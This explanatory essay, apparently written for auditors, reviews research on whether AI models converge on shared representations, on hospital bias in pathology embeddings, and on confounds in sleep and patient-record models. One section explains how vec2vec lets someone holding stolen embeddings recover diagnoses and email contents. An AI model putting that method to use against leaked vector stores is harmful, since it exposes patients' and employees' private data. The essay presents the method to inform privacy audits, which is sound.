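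Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on an overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The proof about co-occurrence predicts that better models share a whole geometry, and the fall in the CKA correlation removes much of the evidence for that.

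Shi and colleagues think the correction may go too far. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.35, and the highest chance score at any of its layers is 0.10. A large model's best layer scores 0.40, but its highest chance score, 0.30, comes from a different layer. The corrected scores are roughly 0.28 and 0.14, so the large model now looks worse, even though its best layer's score may owe little to chance. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. Gröger and colleagues therefore haven't ruled out convergence on an overall arrangement, though it remains unproven.

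### How near is "near"?

With 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the collection, so they are not very near. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more items in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). The overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the image model may match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew.

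So an image model and a language model resemble A and C in the table more than A and B, because they agree on the broad groups but order the items within each group differently. This seems to contradict what Gröger and colleagues found, but the "local" neighbourhoods in their test were 1% of a small collection, and so fairly broad.

Shi and colleagues object that keeping the number of neighbours fixed while the collection grows makes the test finer, so at least part of the fall reflects the change of scale. That is true, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test, so agreement at this finer scale is possible, even though an image model paired with a language model doesn't reach it.

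Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write increasingly long descriptions of each photograph, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also tested whether better language models continue to align more closely with image models. For newer models, the trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction, but it levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. This counts against the idea that greater ability alone forces models into one arrangement, though they kept the image models fixed, which may have limited how far agreement could rise.

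### Links without distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the measures differed in two ways. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two differences. Their global measure that ignores distances counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. After correction for chance, agreement on the tree generally rose with model size, as agreement on neighbours did.

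They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the models:

$$w = e^{-|\log d_1 - \log d_2|/t},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two lengths after rescaling and $t$ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight at $t=1$ and 39% at $t=0.1$. On average, the models kept 83–86% of their agreement at the first setting, 35–39% at the second, and less than 6% at $t=0.01$. Some fall is inevitable with a stricter test. The more informative result is that the link between agreement and model size also faded. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

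The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weak. In the table of nine photographs, the trees for A and B have eight links each and share six, a score of 0.75. All six shared links are within groups, and neither link that joins two groups in A appears in B. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. The other shared links are more common than chance would predict, but they show no established trend with size.

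Separately trained models agree only weakly on distances, which matters to auditors when a company replaces one vendor's encoder with another's. Many items will probably keep their close neighbours, but a rule such as "treat anything above a cosine of 0.8 as a match" may behave quite differently.

### What the agreement is about

Some agreement doesn't come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 questions to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them with random weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones, and their nearest neighbours also overlapped more (0.592 against 0.435). Shuffling wouldn't remove this similarity, because networks of similar design that read the same question produce representations related by more than chance. A high score between two language models therefore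 doesn't show that either has learned anything about the world. The result weakens comparisons between image and language models less, because those models receive different inputs.

Agreement between models isn't a sign that they are accurate. Usama and Chang measured how similar the models' representations were, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), and found higher similarity on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics questions. An auditor shouldn't treat agreement with a second vendor's model as independent confirmation.

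Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, defend the hypothesis by proposing that models share a record of which objects have which attributes, much like the lists of attributes that explain word analogies. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and found that the rewritten vectors often agreed better between images and text than the originals did. If models store the same attributes but weight them differently, they will agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Language models and text encoders also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if more data makes the shared signal clearer.

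This makes a common cause quite plausible, but that cause could be the world or people's habits in recording it. People photograph and write about weddings far more than drains. Similarly, two streaming services with the same sort of customers would end up with similar film vectors. If those customers have the same viewing habits as the four viewers in the toy table, each service will give the wedding comedy and the ghost story the same vector, which doesn't make the films themselves any more alike.

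*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a related problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state inside a model responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. A second model with the same pattern of responses doesn't help, because it fits both descriptions equally well. Landau and Keren look for the answer in the role the state plays when the system performs a task, as function-based theories do.

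*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It objects that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't a representation. This seems fixable by saying that models converge on a representation *of* the distribution. The disjunction problem is harder to fix, because even perfect agreement between models wouldn't give us a standard by which both could be wrong.

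### Translating vectors without a dictionary

Within a single kind of data, the agreement is strong enough to allow translation between models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, which converts one text encoder's vectors into another's. It trains on vectors of a million passages from each encoder, with no passage in common.

One small network maps each model's vectors into a shared space, and another maps them out again. Training has three main objectives. A separate network trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones should be unable to do so. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. The dot products between texts' vectors should stay about the same after translation. For one pair of encoders, removing the dot-product objective cut the rate of exact matches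 from 91% to zero.

This can work without any pairs because a million passages form an irregular cloud, with dense regions and gaps in particular places, and there may be only one good way to lay it over another cloud of similar shape. The circle of months, by contrast, is so regular that it fits onto another unlabelled circle in 24 ways.

To test the translations, Jha and colleagues checked how often a translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to any of 8,191 others. These are some of the results:

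| From → to | Without translation | With vec2vec | With vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR → Stella | 0% | 99% | 27% |
| E5 → GTR | 0% | 82% | 1% |
| GTE → Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are much better evidence of a shared structure than the perfect scores are. GTE and Stella both derive from an earlier model, BERT, and the last row shows that their vectors match without any translation. The shared structure is weaker for medical records, which differ from the questions and Wikipedia passages used for training. Translations to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, matched between 0% and 72% of texts.

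Jha and colleagues regard their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, limited to models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. The results support this limited claim well and are consistent with the fine-grained agreement between language models in Koepke and colleagues' test. They provide little evidence about whether models trained on images and models trained on text learn the same representation.

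### What a store of vectors gives away

Suppose someone steals a company's database of text vectors but not the texts or the encoder. The coordinates are unlabeled, and the thief can't encode new text for comparison. With vec2vec, the thief can translate the vectors into the space of a public encoder and compare them there with the vectors of any words.

Jha and colleagues tested this translation on hospital records, using a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted a record as a success if at least one of the ten descriptions closest to its vector applied to the patient. For encoders from different families, the success rate was 9–36%, compared with 3–20% without translation. When both encoders came from BERT, translation was often unnecessary. For example, comparing Stella's vectors for the records directly with GTE's vectors for the disease descriptions succeeded for 98% of the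 records.

They also tried to reconstruct the text of 50 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. For some pairs of encoders, a language model used as a judge classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original. This is a weak standard, and the reconstructions were rough. An email about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled sentence about an "upcoming expense statement". But other reconstructions included names of people and companies, financial information and lunch orders.

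The method has practical limits. The rate of exact matches was only 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders, but rose to 81% with 50,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run. A thief would need some way to recognise a good run without knowing the right answers. These obstacles may not last, as *mini-vec2vec* (2025) already does the alignment with linear transformations.

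All of this could work even if the stolen vectors meant nothing by themselves. The public encoder links positions to words because it takes text as input. Relations among the vectors then make it possible to match the stolen ones to the encoder's positions. This might encourage people who think meaning lies in relations between concepts.

An auditor should therefore reject the claim that a company has anonymised its documents by keeping only their vectors. The vectors need the same access controls as the documents, and the company should delete a document's vector when it deletes the document. The auditor can also ask for a recovery test on documents whose contents the company knows, using both an encoder from the same family as the company's and an unrelated one. If the test recovers a diagnosis, the anonymisation claim is false, but a failed test shows only that one method didn't work in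 that test.

Jha and colleagues didn't test vectors for viewers and films that are learned only from a viewing log. No public encoder turns a film into such a vector, so a thief would need something like a second service's vectors for many of the same films. The two services' audiences would also have to be similar enough for the two sets of vectors to line up.

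## Tissue slides: embeddings that record the hospital

How people record data can shape an embedding as much as what they record. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from pathology, because researchers can compare the same kinds of tissue from many hospitals.

To look for cancer, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it purple and pink with two dyes (haematoxylin and eosin), and scans it. The scan is too big for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into small square patches. A pathology foundation model is an encoder that turns patches into general-purpose vectors. Hospitals and companies then train small classifiers on the vectors to detect tumours, grade them or predict mutations.

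Most of these encoders learn from patches without diagnoses. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe, applied to 500 million patches from about 575,000 slides. A program takes ten crops of each patch, randomly flips and blurs them, and changes their colours, including the strength of each dye. One copy of the network receives one crop, and a second, slowly updated copy receives another. Training pulls the first copy's output towards the second's, while another term in the loss keeps the vectors spread out.

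Both crops come from the same slide, so they share a hospital and scanner. As with other photographs, the vectors can retain any feature that the program doesn't change. Random colour changes hide some of the differences between hospitals' images, but probably not differences in scanner sharpness or file compression.

### Where the look comes from

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces a hospital's signature to several sources. Laboratories either freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, and each method leaves its own marks. They also use different dye recipes and staining times, and their scanners differ in calibration and resolution. Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat.

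Researchers trained networks to recognise which site had sent a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slides. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network scores a slide from the right site higher than a slide from elsewhere. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the networks averaged between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so most of what identifies a site presumably comes from how laboratories make the slides.

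### Counting neighbours

Foundation models train on far more varied slides, which might have solved the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested this on ten public models, using patches from TCGA slides. The patches covered five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and came from five centres that had each supplied slides of several of these cancers. Each available combination of cancer and centre contributed ten slides, with ten patches per slide, giving 2,000 patches in total.

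Their robustness index compares how often a patch's nearest neighbours share its cancer type with how often they share its centre:

$$\text{index} = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches. Of the 50 nearest neighbours of patch $i$ by cosine similarity, $t_i$ share its cancer type and $c_i$ share its centre. Suppose one breast-cancer patch has these 50 neighbours:

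| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 24 | 6 |
| Other cancer | 16 | 4 |

Thirty neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, so this patch alone would give 30/40 = 0.75. The full index adds up the counts for all patches before dividing.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon. Even random vectors would score about 1 on these data, because a random neighbour is about as likely to come from the same cancer type as from the same centre. The index therefore measures the balance between the two signals, not how much of either the vectors contain. A linear probe on Virchow2's vectors still predicted the centre with 96% accuracy, against 79% for the cancer type. The figures for Phikon-v2 were 99% and 83%.

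When de Jong and colleagues mapped the vectors in two dimensions, the patches generally grouped more clearly by centre than by cancer. On the Phikon-v2 map, a patch's position was almost enough to identify its centre. The chance of two patches sharing a centre kept falling with distance, well beyond close neighbours and out to the most distant patches.

To check whether this affects predictions, they classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes. If the vote labels a breast patch as colon, the colon patches among its neighbours caused the error. All five centres had supplied both breast and colon cancers, so if the centre made no difference, about a fifth of those colon patches would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours did, and the share was above a fifth for every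 model. De Jong and his co-authors call wrong-class neighbours from the same centre "same-centre confounders".

Logistic regression weighs each entry of the vector, so it could in principle ignore those that record the centre. But it tended to fail on the same patches that the vote misclassified because of their centre. This evidence is weaker, since some patches may be hard for any method.

### The models of 2026

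In June 2026, BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, announced PathoROB, a benchmark it built with several partners, covering about 100,000 patches and 34 medical centres. PathoROB's version of the index excludes neighbours that match in both cancer and centre, or in neither. In the table above, that leaves 6 neighbours with the same cancer from another centre and 16 with another cancer from the same centre, for a score of 6/(6 + 16) = 0.27. Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the old scale.

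The table shows some scores from PathoROB's three sources of slides. They come from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), except HERO's, which its developers reported. The last column shows the average after Filiot's team trained each model further to make it less sensitive to scanners and stains.

| Model | Lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Several cancers (TCGA) | Oesophagus | Average | Average after further training |
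|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| HERO | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 | |

HERO scored higher than Virchow2 with less than a fifth as many slides, so a better score doesn't always require a bigger archive. Its developers balanced the patches by appearance so that common tissue wouldn't dominate rare tissue, but they didn't isolate the effect of this step.

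The averages also conceal a good deal. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that fewer than half of the lymph-node patches affect the index at all, for any of the 20 patch models they tested. The other patches have no informative neighbour among their closest eleven. They propose a margin that gives every patch a score:

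$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{biology}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{biology}}}$$

$d_{\text{biology}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches from another hospital with the same diagnosis, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest from the same hospital with a different diagnosis. If $d_{\text{biology}}$ is 0.3 and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is 0.2, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2, about the median for Phikon-v2. Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive median margin on the lymph nodes. Even for Virchow2, 13% of the patches had a margin of zero or less, and for Hibou-L 99% did.

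Some models combine all the patches from a slide into one vector. Grisi and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and only PRISM had a positive median. All four medians were negative on a larger set of biopsies labelled with six grades instead of "benign" and "cancer", though the two sets also differ in other ways.

### One error, from training to a new hospital

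Suppose a company trains a tumour classifier on 2,000 patches from two hospitals.

| | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that labels every patch from A as tumour and every patch from B as normal gets 1,800 patches right. If the company sets aside a random tenth of the patches for testing, test accuracy will also be about 90%, because the test patches have the same imbalance. If a third hospital whose slides look like B's then buys the classifier, the classifier will label every patch normal and miss every tumour.

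A real classifier would probably learn tissue features as well as the look of the hospital's slides, so it would fail less completely. BIFOLD describes one that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had linked with healthy tissue. This is clearly an error, because the patch contains a tumour whatever the training data looked like, whereas it was hard to say what would make a film's vector wrong about genre.

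Grisi and his co-authors measured the partial failures by training classifiers on prostate biopsies in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to complete, then testing them on balanced data from the same two hospitals. On average over that range, classifiers using Prov-GigaPath vectors lost 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, and those using PRISM vectors lost 7.8%. Among the 20 patch models, those with higher median margins generally lost less.

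The usual tests can also miss this fault in published research. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 properties of patients and tumours, first with slides from each site in both the training and test data, then with each site in only one of them. AUC fell by an average of 0.069, and 20 of the 56 properties that had seemed predictable no longer were.

Patients differ between sites, which could explain some of that drop. Lin and Zhou (2024), in *Impact of Stain Variation and Color Normalization for Prognostic Predictions in Pathology*, kept the patients the same by using two batches of slides that a laboratory had cut from the same tissue blocks at different times. A network trained on one batch to predict disease progression had an AUC of 0.74–0.81 on slides from that batch and 0.52–0.53 on the other, barely better than guessing.

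So an auditor should ask for a table of diagnoses by hospital, and for test results from hospitals that supplied no training data. AUC alone isn't enough, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1, AUC stays the same, but some patients' scores fall below the threshold for treatment. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides on different scanners in which the predicted probabilities shifted while AUC hardly changed.

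### What the remedies gain and cost

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a reference. It takes little compute and no retraining, but the gain is small. In Howard and colleagues' tests, networks could still identify the site with an average AUC above 0.85 after every normalisation method tested. Kömen, Dippel and Marienwald (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that hospital signatures survived normalisation in foundation models and dominated the distances between vectors. Normalisation didn't fix Lin and Zhou's network either. It may also damage the image. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional methods shift the vectors even of models that are already robust to staining, perhaps because the methods alter more than colour.

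A second approach corrects the vectors afterwards. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* applies a method from genetics that estimates, for each hospital and each entry of the vector, a shift $\gamma$ and a stretch $\delta$, and then undoes both:

$$y^* = \frac{y - \alpha - \gamma}{\delta} + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the entry's overall average. If that average is 5 and a hospital has a shift of 2 and a stretch of 2, a value of 9 becomes (9 − 5 − 2)/2 + 5 = 6.

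Subtracting each hospital's average causes problems when the hospitals have different patients. Suppose an entry is 10 for every tumour and 0 for all normal tissue, with no hospital signature. In the two-hospital example, A's average is 9 and B's is 1. After the subtraction, a tumour from A becomes 1, a tumour from B becomes 9, and normal tissue from B becomes −1. A's tumours are now closer to B's normal tissue than to B's tumours, so the correction has created a hospital difference where there was none. Engineers can avoid this by also giving the method the diagnoses, if they have them.

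The measured gains vary. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho transformed the vectors of eight models and made all of them robust by the index, with accuracy above 96% at classifying tissue. But according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the PathoROB team still found drops in performance between centres after combining stain normalisation with statistical correction. De Jong and colleagues had expected something like this, because the directions that record the centre probably overlap with those that record disease.

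Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict the hospital from the vectors, and penalises the main network when those predictions are accurate. Zhang (2026) reports in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* that disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on data from outside the training set. The method generally needs hospital labels and serves one task at a time. If hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, the penalty will also tend to remove information about the diagnosis from the vectors.

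The remaining option is to change the data. If every hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, the classifier in the example would gain nothing from recognising a hospital's slides by their appearance. But a specialist cancer centre may have few normal slides, and discarding its surplus tumour patches wastes rare cases. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found, however, that foundation models were more robust when the training data included even a few slides with varied stains.

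Engineers can also build better positive pairs. SPECTRA, the method in the contrastive fine-tuning paper, uses a public set of 46 kinds of tissue that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven devices. Each positive pair shows the same spot under two combinations of stain and scanner. All the wrong answers come from the same combination as the right one, so recognising the scanner doesn't help the model find the match.

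SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. On 38 slide-level tasks, average AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. But predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models, and on one set of TCGA patches, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost real biology; the experiments don't show which.

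Filiot and colleagues are more optimistic. Their further training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and they report no trade-off with performance, although a few individual scores fell slightly. They haven't published how the training works, so an auditor can test the two models they released but can't check what the training treated as irrelevant.

### Deciding what counts as biology

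All of these remedies depend on a decision about which differences matter. Stain normalisation treats colour as irrelevant, while ComBat and adversarial training treat whatever goes with the hospital label as irrelevant. SPECTRA treats any difference between its paired patches as irrelevant, including real differences in the tissue, since slides with different stains come from neighbouring slices that don't contain exactly the same cells. The original training objective can't settle which differences matter, because it rewards agreement between crops of one patch, and both the tumour and the scanner contribute to that agreement.

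Even experts sometimes find it hard to decide whether to remove a hospital's signature. In TCGA, the stage of the disease varied between sites for all six cancers that Howard and his co-authors examined. If one hospital treats mostly advanced cases, signs of advanced disease are part of its signature, and removing the signature could remove information that doctors need. Leaving the signature in is also risky, because patients' ethnicity varied between sites too, and networks could predict ethnicity from the signature.

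"Hospital" may be the wrong label for what these embeddings record. Filiot and colleagues mapped Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres. The three centres that used the same model of scanner formed one cluster, and the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own. A correction based on hospital names would treat those three centres separately, and could miss the change when one of them buys a new scanner. Grisi and colleagues' margin has the same limitation, because it can only detect a confounder that someone has thought to label. An auditor should therefore ask which labels the company used, who chose them, and whether a pathologist reviewed what the correction removed.

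## Sleep recordings and patient records: prediction without a stated reason

Models trained on sleep recordings and patient records now make forecasts such as whether someone will have dementia in six years. A pathologist can easily recognise a tumour classifier's mistakes by looking at the tissue, but nobody can tell from a night of sleep whether a dementia forecast is right. Researchers instead check the forecasts against what later happened to the patients, which measures their accuracy but doesn't explain them.

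### Matching one signal to the others

An overnight sleep study, or polysomnography, records brain activity and eye movements, the heart's electrical activity, muscle activity and breathing. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called SleepFM on over 585,000 hours of these recordings from about 65,000 people. SleepFM turns every five minutes of each kind of signal into a vector of 128 numbers.

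The positive pairs come from signals recorded from one person at the same time. Leave-one-out contrastive training teaches the model to match the vector for one kind of signal, such as the heart signal, to the average of the vectors for the other three, and does this for each kind in turn. The InfoNCE loss uses this average as the true partner and the corresponding averages from the other 31 clips in the batch as the random alternatives.

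When a sleeper's breathing pauses, the chest stops moving, the heart rate changes and the brain may briefly wake. These signals all contain traces of the same event, so encoding the event helps to match them. As with altered photographs, training favours whatever the views share, which could include electrical interference that one machine adds to every channel. Encoding lasting traits of the sleeper also helps, since most of the wrong candidates presumably come from other people. A small network trained on the finished vectors estimated age with an average error of 7.3 years and classified sex with an AUC of 0.86.

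### What a C-index of 0.85 means

To predict disease, Thapa and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network on the vectors from a whole night, plus the patient's age and sex. They took the outcomes from the later medical records of patients at Stanford's sleep clinic and counted a condition only if it first appeared more than seven days after the sleep study. The model predicted 130 of 1,041 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75 in patients who weren't in the training data. The C-index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.78 for stroke.

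The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Suppose Eva develops dementia after two years and Finn after five, Gus is still healthy after eight, and Hana leaves the study healthy after one. Nobody knows whether Hana fell ill before the others, so only the three pairs without her count. If the model gives Eva a risk score of 0.9, Finn 0.3 and Gus 0.5, it ranks Eva correctly above both men but wrongly puts Gus above Finn, so the C-index is 2/3, or 0.67. As with AUC, guessing gives about 0.5 and only the ranking matters, so a C-index of 0.85 doesn't measure how likely a patient is to develop dementia.

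A high AUC can also be easy to reach. Suppose half of the patients without prostate cancer are women. A model that ranks every man above every woman and otherwise guesses gets all the comparisons with women right and half of those with men, for an AUC of 0.75. SleepFM's AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but if the test included women, sex alone would account for much of that.

The comparison with simpler models is therefore more informative than the count of 130. The main baseline used age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity, more personal information than SleepFM received. A second baseline used SleepFM's design, the same signals, and age and sex, but had no contrastive training. The table shows average AUCs for predicting disease within six years.

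| Type of condition | Personal details only | Signals, no contrastive training | SleepFM without age and sex | SleepFM with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

When SleepFM isn't given age and sex, it predicts tumours only as well as personal details alone do. Its vectors contain a good estimate of age, so it may be predicting cancer largely from that. Age can't explain the neurological results, because personal details predict those conditions much less accurately than the sleep signals do.

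### Which signals carry the prediction

Thapa and colleagues measured performance separately for each sleep stage and each kind of signal, and trained separate models on each kind of signal. Brain signals were the best predictors of mental and neurological conditions, breathing signals of respiratory and metabolic conditions, and heart signals of circulatory disease. Most sleep stages contributed about equally, though light sleep and REM sleep were slightly better for some conditions. Using all signals together worked best overall.

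These results fit what doctors know about the body, and they make it less likely that the model depends entirely on some artefact. But they only show which signals help prediction, not what information in them the model uses. Breathing signals, for example, were particularly good at predicting senile dementia. This could be because they reflect interrupted breathing, general frailty or the effect of a drug, and the breakdown can't distinguish between these. Thapa and colleagues suggest that SleepFM probably combines several known risk factors, such as broken sleep and breathing problems, but acknowledge that more work is needed to explain individual predictions. One possible intervention is to replace pauses in breathing with normal breathing from the same night's recording and see whether the predicted risk falls.

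An auditor can use the later diagnosis to tell whether the forecast was wrong, but not whether the vector was, because nobody has said what any part of the vector should record.

### From diagnosis codes to vectors

A patient record is mostly a list of dated codes for diagnoses, tests and drugs. For example, E11 is type 2 diabetes in the international ICD-10 system. The simplest way to turn these codes into vectors is the method used for word vectors. *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research* (2025) describes software that computes the PMI of codes that occur near each other in a hospital's records, then compresses the resulting table into short vectors. These are ID embeddings, which don't use the codes' written descriptions, so the software can supplement them with vectors that a language model computes from those descriptions.

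Newer models also use the order and timing of the codes. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which works much like a chatbot's language model. It gives each diagnosis a vector of 120 numbers, adds the patient's age at the time, and uses these to predict the next diagnosis and its timing. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The vectors for diseases in the same ICD-10 chapter ended up close together, although the model received no information about chapters. Delphi-2M matched standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia but predicted diabetes less well than a single blood measurement, HbA1c.

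Contrastive training also works on patient records. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, used the hospital histories of 7.4 million people in Austria. They made two copies of each history, randomly deleted some visits and codes from each copy, and trained an encoder to match the two.

All of these methods learn from what someone wrote down, and the codes in a patient's record depend on more than the patient's illness. *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction* notes that how often a code recurs depends partly on the doctor's practice and on whether the disease counts towards the practice's quality targets.

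### A blood test at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative doctors' decisions to order tests are. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, simply having had the test was associated with three-year survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For most of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. The 22 exceptions included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

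They then compared how well the tests' results and timing worked as predictors, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same kind. Results or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with a high count. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly very sick, so the hour of the test reflects a judgement that the doctor may never have written down. Whether the patient was in hospital overnight explained only part of the pattern.

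Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, with one kind of test at a time, so their figures don't show that the timing of tests would predict survival better than the results in a model with the whole record. Some blood values also change naturally over the day. But their finding means that an encoder trained on records can predict survival well by picking up what doctors were worried about.

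### Illness or patterns of care?

Recent models can pick up patterns that come from gaps in patient records. UK Biobank has hospital records for only some of its volunteers at any given time, and hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M predicts a rate of septicaemia eight times higher for people with any other hospital record than for people without one. Some of the difference may reflect real illness, but they think part of it comes from the gaps in the data.

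Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the vectors of a model of hospital records. One direction responded to a combination of three kinds of drug that doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators. This direction is easy to name, but the name describes a treatment and only indirectly the illness being treated. The name also may not apply after retraining, since only 21% of the directions reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values.

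They also found that entries from the end of a hospital stay can reveal the outcome being predicted. A simple classifier on the model's vectors predicted death with an AUC of 0.975 when given the whole record of an intensive care stay, and 0.914 when given only the first 48 hours. The later entries include orders for comfort care, which doctors write when they already expect the patient to die.

It is harder to work out how much of a model's accuracy depends on such patterns. In the Austrian data, the vectors' main direction of variation tracked age, the number of diagnoses and the number of hospital visits. Ledebur and colleagues then compared patients of similar age, sex and risk on a standard score of existing illnesses. Within five years, 60.6% of those whose vectors suggested extra risk had died in hospital or received two new types of diagnosis, compared with 48.6% of those whose vectors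 suggested less risk. But the first group had averaged 5.1 earlier hospital visits, against 3.2 in the other, and frequent visits give patients more chances to receive a new diagnosis. The vectors kept their small advantage after the researchers accounted for the time since the last admission, but this check didn't include the number of visits. Ledebur and colleagues say they can't tell whether the patterns reflect disease, contact with hospitals or fixed traits of the patients.

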